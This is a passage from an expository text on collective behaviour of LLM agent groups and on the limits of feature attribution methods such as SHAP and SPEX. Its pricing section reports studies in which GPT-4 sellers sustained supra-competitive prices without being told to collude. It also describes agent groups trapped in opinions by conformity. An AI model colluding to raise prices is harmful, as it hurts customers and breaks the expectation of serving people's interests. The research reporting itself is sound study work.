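With language models, shared training data becomes a serious alternative explanation. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put groups of such agents through the naming game, an older model of how people come to use the same word for something. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. A standard group had 24 agents that all ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. The game repeats four steps:

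1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, ten letters in random order and a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50.
4. The result goes into both agents' memories.

The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but none to aim for general agreement.

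At the start, two agents rarely pick the same letter. Their next choice depends mostly on whether they matched. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after an initial match and switched 97.3% of the time after an initial mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead by chance therefore enters more agents' memories, so more agents use it, until the whole group does. Groups on all four models reached agreement this way, as did groups of 200 agents and groups that chose among 26 letters.

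Training data alone is unlikely to explain the agreement, because agents with a common favourite would have matched from the beginning. It does explain the agreement in one variant, where the list contained the whole alphabet. Individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with other agents, and the groups always settled on A.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) provides further evidence that shared training does not guarantee agreement. In some of its games, players can follow either the meaning of the labels or the strategy that works best among copies of the same player. The agents generally failed to choose consistently between the two, even when the meaning was clear to all of them.

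Replacing each partner's real letter with a random one would be a cleaner control for the naming game. Agents would still converge if they followed a common script, but not if they depended on one another's choices.

### A bias that the first choice does not show

The letters are interchangeable, so each should win about equally often. In fact some won much more often than others, even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents' first choices showed no significant preference among the ten letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in the two-letter game, where Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M:

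| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 |
| One meeting (average over possible results) | 0.487 |
| Two meetings (average over the likeliest results) | 0.563 |
| Played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M | 0.848 |
| Played Q and saw M, then played M and saw Q | 0.549 |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 0.5, but the third is not. The last two rows, which describe the same history with the letters exchanged, show why. If the model treated Q and M alike, the two chances would add up to 1, but they add up to about 1.4. Agents that have failed with both letters tend to go back to M, so their partners see M more often and the group gradually shifts towards it.

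These agents' bias appeared only once they had a history. An experimenter can find it in a single agent by writing an invented history into the prompt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this for every possible history in the two-word game. Each meeting has four possible results, so a memory of up to five meetings can take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. For each one, they extracted the model's probability of choosing either word. They then simulated whole groups by drawing from these probabilities, without running the model again, and the results closely matched games between live agents.

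This largely settles the question of hidden bias. One agent's responses, together with the rule that pairs agents at random, are enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. But it would be very hard to predict the winning word from a list of 1,365 probabilities without simulating many meetings. That makes the collective bias a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense, where one can derive the outcome only by simulation.

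For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for xₖ, the share of agents that have history k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after it meets an agent with history j. The equation predicts which word wins in a large group, but it has 1,365 variables, so it is not the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

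Agents' first choices are a poor predictor of which word their group will favour. Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words on four models, with 1,000 runs for each group of 24 agents. Some groups strengthened the agents' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where the agents had none. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". All four models gave nearly identical first choices between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents converged on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents on "his". A standard naming-game simulation that included the initial preference fitted Phi-4 best, but even for that model it was far off on five of the eleven pairs.

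Group size also affects the outcome. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. In a small group, chance events early in a run can lead the agents to settle on either word, whereas in a large group these events average out and the result depends on the built-in asymmetry. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Testing one group size may therefore be of little use in predicting how another will behave.

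*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the same stored probabilities to study agents on networks, so it extends the game to new settings but adds no evidence about newer models.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data probably included descriptions of such games, so the models may simply be reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the matching choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that the whole game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation code makes agents keep the last matched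 word, which would make agreement trivial.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that every model they questioned interpreted the prompt as a game against a single opponent. The best strategy for that game is to keep using the first letter that works. In a group, this would lead different pairs to settle on different letters and prevent general agreement. They also argue that the code's rule, which treats all words alike, cannot explain why some words win more often.

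The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, because no published study could have taught a model to choose M over Q. A collective bias also appeared with two reworded prompts, and with random six-character strings that the researchers chose because agents showed no initial preference between them. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training developed the bias even sooner, by the second meeting.

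It is less convincing about the habit of repeating what worked, which a model could easily have picked up from texts on game theory. But agents with learned responses can still produce an outcome that none of them would reach alone. The leakage objection is more damaging when researchers use such groups as stand-ins for human societies, because the model may have already learned the result they hope to discover. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing a game that no model can have seen, but admit that it is hard to invent one that is also of research interest.

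Prompt wording seems to affect the strength of behaviour in these games more than its type. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study of agents on a two-dimensional lattice in which rewording the prompt changed how strongly individual agents responded but left the collective behaviour qualitatively similar.

### Minorities that flip a group and majorities that trap it

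Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it was to change a group's established choice of letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. In earlier laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was 25%. The letter that groups tended to choose anyway was harder to displace, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the other letter even without committed agents.

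In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite these reversals as evidence against data leakage. The reversals rule out a script with a fixed letter, but not a learned rule of switching whenever partners stop matching, which would have much the same effect.

A group can also get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose on their own. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, the software picked an agent, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked for its own. The agents had no memory, and the prompt gave them no incentive to agree.

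The researchers tracked m, the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ · (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own bias towards the first opinion.

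If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else holds the second. A large group that starts out almost unanimous for the second opinion will stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting a view they would not have favoured in an even split. If h is 0.3, an agent chooses the first opinion 77% and 6% of the time in the same two situations, and the group moves to the first opinion. The outcome changes when h is about 0.27. A small change in the agents' individual tendencies can thus decide whether the whole group stays with the second opinion.

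With Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 90% of the agents started with the second, virtually every group stayed trapped there. This effect depends on the model and the topic. Groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always moved towards the first opinion, and Gemma groups always moved from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Groups could be trapped in the disfavoured opinion for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed trapped from those that recovered.

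A group can also stay trapped after the cause is removed. In one run, 35 agents with fixed positions pushed a Gemma group of 50 to the opposite side on the gender question, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

As in the naming game, an agent's full response curve predicts the group's behaviour well, but its choice in an evenly split group is misleading. The curve does not show whether the agents are responding to other agents at all. A language model might be swayed simply because one opinion keeps recurring in a long list. This could be tested by showing an isolated agent the same list, but describing it as the output of a random generator, for example, instead of the views of its peers. If the curve stayed the same, "conformity" would be the wrong name for the mechanism, though a group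 could still trap itself through it.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing experiments test whether agents can reach an outcome that benefits them at customers' expense without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 earlier periods, along with its own notes to itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was also a program. The agents could not send each other messages.

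In the simplest version, seller i sells this quantity at price pᵢ:

qᵢ = 100 · e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Each unit costs 1 to supply. At the competitive benchmark, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each, and neither can gain in a single period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if two independent sellers were charging 1.92, one could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 41 in that period, leaving the other with about 20. High prices are therefore hard to sustain unless each seller expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

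Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were clearly higher with the first, and total profits came close to what a single owner would make.

The sellers seem to have influenced each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and this response faded over several periods. The researchers also restarted the simulation from an early period after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that such a note can raise prices, but not how often that happened in the original runs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans from those runs mentioned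 price wars.

The sellers might also have priced high for simpler reasons, such as a reluctance to try low prices. In some runs with the first prompt, prices ended above the level a single owner would choose, which reduces joint profit and looks more like a mistake than skilful collusion. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because Fish and colleagues picked GPT-4 for doing best in a test with only one seller. But an agent can price well alone and still explore too little when it has a rival.

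The usual definition of algorithmic collusion does not separate coordination between agents from high prices that each agent would charge anyway. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without human design to collude. Two sellers would meet this definition even if each would charge a high price whatever the other did. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several goods divided the market between them. This is harder to explain by a general tendency to charge high prices, because the agents have to specialise in different goods.

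The result seems to extend beyond one old model. Fish and colleagues report that it also holds for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, for sellers that use different pricing agents, and when the prompt tells agents to discount future profits. The finding with different agents makes it less likely that the result arises only because two copies of one model behave alike, though different models may still have learned about price wars from similar texts.

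A more direct control would be to pair one agent with a recording of a rival's prices from an earlier run. The agent would see a realistic market but could not affect the rival's prices. If it discovered that it could undercut the rival without being punished, and lowered its price, the high prices in the original experiment would have depended on the rival's reactions. If it kept its price just as high, they would have come from a disposition that each agent brought to the market.

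## Why additive scores lose interactions

In the pricing experiments, it was hard to tell whether high prices came from each seller separately or from the way the sellers responded to each other. The same difficulty arises inside a single model when the effect of one input feature depends on another. An interaction is the part of an effect that exists only when two or more features are present together. LIME and SHAP share a formula that has no term for interactions, so they spread each interaction over the features' separate scores, and a reader cannot recover it from those scores.

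### Different functions with the same scores

The function AND takes two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. It returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it equals a × b. We want to explain its output at a = b = 1, with a = b = 0 as the baseline.

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change from 0 to 1. If a changes first, it adds nothing because b is still 0, and b then adds 1. In the other order, b adds nothing and a adds 1, so each input gets a score of ½. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The slope of a × b with respect to a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 1, gives a score of ½, and the same calculation applies to b.

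The average (a + b)/2 also gets ½ and ½, since each input adds ½ whatever the other one is. But if we set a to 0, AND drops from 1 to 0, while the average drops only to ½. The function OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1, also gets ½ and ½, but it stays at 1. So we can't tell from a score of ½ whether removing a would remove all, half or none of the output.

Exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline for each is 0. Switching the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and then switching the other lowers it by 1. Shapley values average each input's effect over both orders, so both values are 0. A function that always returns 0 gets the same scores, although setting either input back to 0 changes the output of exclusive-or from 0 to 1.

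| Function | Output at a = b = 1 | Scores of a and b | Output after setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Average | 1 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| OR | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A local surrogate has the same problem. If we fit a weighted sum to the four combinations of inputs and count them equally, the slopes are ½ and ½ for AND, the average and OR, and zero for exclusive-or. The sum fits the average perfectly, but at every combination it is off by ¼ for AND and by ½ for exclusive-or. Someone who reports the error with the slopes will therefore see that the sum leaves something out, but not what it leaves out.

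These scores are all calculated correctly. If two people can earn a sum only by working together, an equal split is a sensible way to pay them, but it doesn't predict what happens when one of them leaves. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, which makes it hard for the same scores to both divide credit and predict the effect of removing an input. Removing either a or b lowers the output of AND from 1 to 0, so predicting both effects would take a score of 1 for each input. Those scores would add up to 2, but the output rose by only 1.

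### What one can infer from a score

These functions are tiny, and one might hope that scores are more informative about trained networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that there is no general guarantee of this. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
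- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must include models that follow any pattern of interest near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.
- The feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question.

The user wants to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input. For example, a small rise in income might raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan. The user may apply any rule, as long as it relies only on the scores. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both refer to the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

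specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½, and a rule that always gives the same answer achieves 1 + 0. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss on every model in the class, not that scores mislead people half the time in practice.

Two models can receive the same attribution score for an input but respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. For example, suppose two models each have a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

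The general proof does the same for any feature and any score. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away until the score reaches the chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour can then have identical scores, so a rule based only on the scores can't distinguish them. If the rule outputs "raises" with probability p, it is correct with probability p for one model and 1 − p for the other.

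A single input has nothing to interact with, so the theorem exposes a different weakness from the one in the AND example. This weakness arises because the scores must account for the whole distance to the baseline, even though the question is about a small step. Adding interaction terms would not fix it.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. They proved that for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They tried to predict from the scores alone whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output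 was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. The tests favour local methods because they concern small changes to the input, not comparisons with a distant baseline. But people often use SHAP for local questions like these. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, but exclusive-or shows that a feature can have a Shapley value near zero and still affect the output.

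They propose defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. One more run shows whether AND's output stays the same without a. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose we want to know whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, where a response means that a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs at random points will detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. Cickovic and Serafino likewise suggest examining how outputs change under structured "what if" variations in the inputs.

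Scores still have several uses under the theorem. All the methods recover a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. Scores can also provide a shortlist of features to test. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' discovery that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" is easy to check by deleting the word and running the classifier again. The theorem only rules out a general guarantee for people who rely on scores without further tests. It applies to features with a range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. That leaves out words that are simply present or absent, for which the AND example is a more relevant warning.

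### Rankings under correlated inputs

Correlated inputs can make additive scores unstable even in a model without interactions. Suppose b always equals a in the training data. The functions 2a + 3b, 5a and 5b make the same predictions on those data. At a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero, the scores for a and b are 2 and 3 for the first function, 5 and 0 for the second, and 0 and 5 for the third. Each pair of scores is correct for its own model, but retraining with a different random seed could produce a different model and reverse the ranking of a and b.

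Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. No ranking of collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated, can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it matches the order of importance in the model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

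The main assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that training can produce nearly equally good models that rank the two features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must give the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them unless it declares a tie. The proof is only four lines long, and the more interesting question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever the features play symmetrical roles in the data, because the feature the model relies on is then a matter of chance. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

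They also estimate the size of the effect for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. If two features have correlation ρ, the one the first tree happens to use gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. The ratio is about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and about 5 at 0.9. The formula needs further assumptions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and the measured ratios required a correction.

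The work is a preprint by three independent researchers, who checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. The researchers also misstate Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP satisfies both. The central argument doesn't depend on that mistake and is simple enough to check by hand. The 68% figure needs independent confirmation.

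Their solution is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP scores. In the example above, averaging the scores (5, 0) and (0, 5) gives each feature 2.5. But the average describes the training procedure, and an applicant turned down by one model may want to know what that model did. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. This works well in the example, because a and b together get 5 in all three models, whichever of the two the model uses.

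### Measuring an interaction directly

To recover what was lost in the AND example, we can give the interaction its own number. Write v(12) for the output with both features present, v(1) and v(2) for the outputs with only one, and v(0) for the output with neither. The interaction is

I = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0)

The interaction between two features is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone. For AND, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the average, it is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. For OR, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for exclusive-or, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A positive value means the features do more together than separately, while a negative value means they duplicate or cancel each other.

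The same quantity explains the identical scores. With two features, the Shapley value of a feature is its effect alone plus half of the interaction:

φ₁ = (v(1) − v(0)) + I/2

AND gives 0 + ½, the average gives ½ + 0, and OR gives 1 − ½, so all three come to ½. Exclusive-or gives 1 − 1 = 0. If we know v(0) and report I alongside the two scores, we can work out all four outputs.

Real inputs have more than two features, and the interaction of a pair may depend on which others are present. An interaction index therefore averages over those contexts. If T is a set of other features, the interaction of i and j in that context is

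v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight, while the Shapley interaction index uses weights that depend on the size of T. For three features, the corresponding expression is v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(0), and the signs alternate in the same way for larger groups.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is not praise by itself. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. An interaction between the two words expresses the double negative directly. In another example from the paper, a model describes a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches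 showing the ball, while patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, since any one part is enough to show that there is a dog.

### Searching for interactions in long prompts

Interactions are difficult to score because there are so many possible ones. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 single scores, but 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Each interaction doesn't need its own run of the model, since one run provides information about many of them, but a method that lists them all soon becomes impractical. Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier software at about 20 features.

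SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, gets around this by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every set of features. The term for a set is a coefficient multiplied by 1 if an even number of the set's members are present and by −1 if the number is odd. Exclusive-or has a very short description in this form, ½ − ½ × (−1)^(a+b), with one constant and one term for the pair. The search then takes three steps:

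1. Choose the masks using an error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages from a noisy channel. Each run of the model then mixes many terms together in a known way.
2. Run the model on the masked prompts. Where one large term dominates a mixture, the pattern of its sign changes across related masks identifies the set of features it belongs to.
3. Subtract the terms found so far and search the remainder, until nothing new appears.

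The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any mask. Kang and colleagues measure its faithfulness with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean output)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. The best weighted sum reaches ⅔ for AND and 0 for exclusive-or. Using the Shapley values as the weights gives only ⅓ for AND and −1 for exclusive-or, because their sum has to match the output exactly when all features are present and when none are, however poorly it fits when only some are present. This may help explain why SHAP's R² could fall below zero in the experiments.

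The tests covered film reviews and two sets of questions about longer texts. On 10,000 random masks per example, SPEX predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a changed version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the question wrong about 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with words such as "tram" changed little. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".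 When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failures almost disappeared.

This is useful evidence that the interaction led to a better intervention than the single scores did, though it comes from one puzzle and one model. It doesn't show that all four words had to be replaced. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked just as well. Testing every pair and triple would settle this and require at most ten more versions of the prompt.

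SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by about a factor of ten. They noticed that if a group of words has a large interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They fitted decision trees, which are good at learning such nested patterns, to the model's outputs on a few masked prompts and read the interactions off the trees. Across four datasets, the resulting formulas were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those built from single features, and about 200 terms were enough.

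The shortcut works only if the nesting is there. Exclusive-or has a term for the pair of inputs but none for either input alone, so the trees do worse on functions like it. The method may therefore work least well in the cases where single scores fail most completely. Two hundred terms are also a lot for a person to read, and both teams admit that interactions are harder to understand than single scores.

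Features can be parts of a model as well as words. Butler and colleagues also treated the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B as features, switched off different combinations and measured the effect on the model's score on a history exam. The heads contributed mostly independently in the early layers, but interactions mattered more in the later layers, chiefly among heads in the same layer.

A successor called ProxySHAP also fits trees, but extracts the interactions faster and can correct for what the trees miss. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, tested it on 54 datasets and found lower errors than with ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. For interactions among k of n features, they recommend the correction only if n is below 30 or the number of runs is far above nᵏ⁻¹. With 1,000 tokens, that means well over 1,000 runs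 for pairs and well over a million for triples. The estimates are also hard to check on long inputs. The researchers computed exact values by trying every combination only up to 25 features, which already means 33.6 million combinations. Checking estimates on larger inputs requires either a model with a special structure, such as one made of trees, or an indirect measure such as faithfulness.

All these methods rely on only a few interactions being large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that this held for several language models, with 20 randomly chosen inputs per setting. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same for models with up to about 14 billion parameters and lists conditions under which it should be true. One condition is that the network has no interactions among very large groups of features, which assumes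 much of the conclusion. Another is that masking features moves the output in one direction, which is not true of exclusive-or.

Whether a function has few interactions also depends on how one counts them. With ten inputs, a function that returns 1 if an odd number of them are present needs only one term besides the constant in SPEX's form. If every term must be a product of inputs, as in a × b, the same function needs 1,023 terms. AND over ten inputs is a single product but needs 1,024 terms in SPEX's form. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* counts interactions of the AND and OR type, so its result supports SPEX only indirectly.

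### Interactions and emergence

A large interaction does not by itself make a behaviour emergent. AND has an interaction of 1, but anyone can read its output from the rule without simulation, so it fails Bedau's test for weak emergence. It also has no simpler large-scale description of the kind Krakauer and colleagues require.

The size of an interaction can depend on the scale on which we measure the output. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 with neither of two words present, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The interaction is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. But each word doubles the probability, so the interaction is zero if we take logarithms first. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly, because the suddenness can disappear when one changes the metric.

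The choice of features also matters. If we treat "never fails" as one feature, that feature's ordinary score includes the interaction between the two words. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of features and the choice of output among the open problems for language models, where the output might be the probability of one token, the probability of a whole text or the correctness of an answer. An interaction is therefore always relative to an output scale and a way of dividing up the input.

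Even a complete set of interactions may explain little. The five starting cells of the R pentomino have only 32 on-off combinations, so one could calculate every interaction among them exactly and predict the later number of live cells with an R² of 1. But the resulting formula, like the cells' Shapley values, would contain nothing about gliders.

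## Why explaining one output does not explain an ability, a run or a population

Suppose we had exact scores for every input feature, and for every interaction between features, for one output of a model. We would know how that output depended on its input, but we might still not know why the model can add three-digit numbers when a smaller one can't, why an agent failed after 40 steps, or why a group of agents settled on one word instead of another. More precision about the single output would not help, because these questions are about an ability, a run and a population.

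### What each question compares

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from philosophy and the social sciences, *why* questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" For example, someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door instead. Each of these questions needs a different answer.

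*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the other case. For example, oxygen helped one barn burn down, but it doesn't explain why that barn burned and the one next door didn't, because both had oxygen.

A feature attribution also makes a contrast, but it compares the actual input with a baseline in the same model. Explaining an ability requires a comparison between two models. Suppose a large model gives the correct answer to a sum a probability of 0.9, a small model gives it 0.3, and both give it 0.1 when the question is blank. The large model's attribution scores add up to 0.8 and the small model's to 0.2. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would divide the difference of 0.6 among the digits of the question. This might show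 that the large model makes more use of the digits that need carrying, which would be a useful clue. But both models received the same digits, so the cause of the difference lies in their parameters and training.

Explaining why a run failed means comparing it with a run that would have succeeded. For example, a customer asks an agent to book a flight on Tuesday. The agent writes "Thursday" in its notes at step 4 and books a Thursday flight at step 30. An exact attribution for the booking would correctly give a high score to "Thursday" in the notes, but the booking was reasonable given those notes, and the mistake occurred at step 4.

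The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish between an agent's behaviour (the actions it chooses), the outcomes (such as the reward it collects) and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier applications of Shapley values often failed to distinguish the three and did not explain outcomes at all. Their 2023 conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that Shapley values for an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, explain its decisions but not its performance.

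Suppose a robot turns left if a lamp is red and right if it is green, and both routes lead to the same reward. The lamp gets the whole score for the robot's choice and a score of zero for the robot's reward, and both scores are correct. Beechey and colleagues therefore set up a separate Shapley calculation for each target. Shapley values can explain outcomes if someone defines the outcome as the thing to be divided. However, their method still assigns scores to what the agent observes in a particular state, so the scores alone would not be enough to trace the booking back to step 4.

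### A crowd in which one person changes

Explaining a population's behaviour means explaining why the group reached one outcome when a very similar group could have reached another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

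If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, and the other 99 people stay the same, the riot ends with one rioter. The person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter.

In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd this happens at 100%, and in the altered crowd at 1%. The average threshold hardly matters, as a comparison of four crowds of 100 shows:

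| Thresholds | Average threshold | People who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, …, 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, …, 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 1 | 0 |
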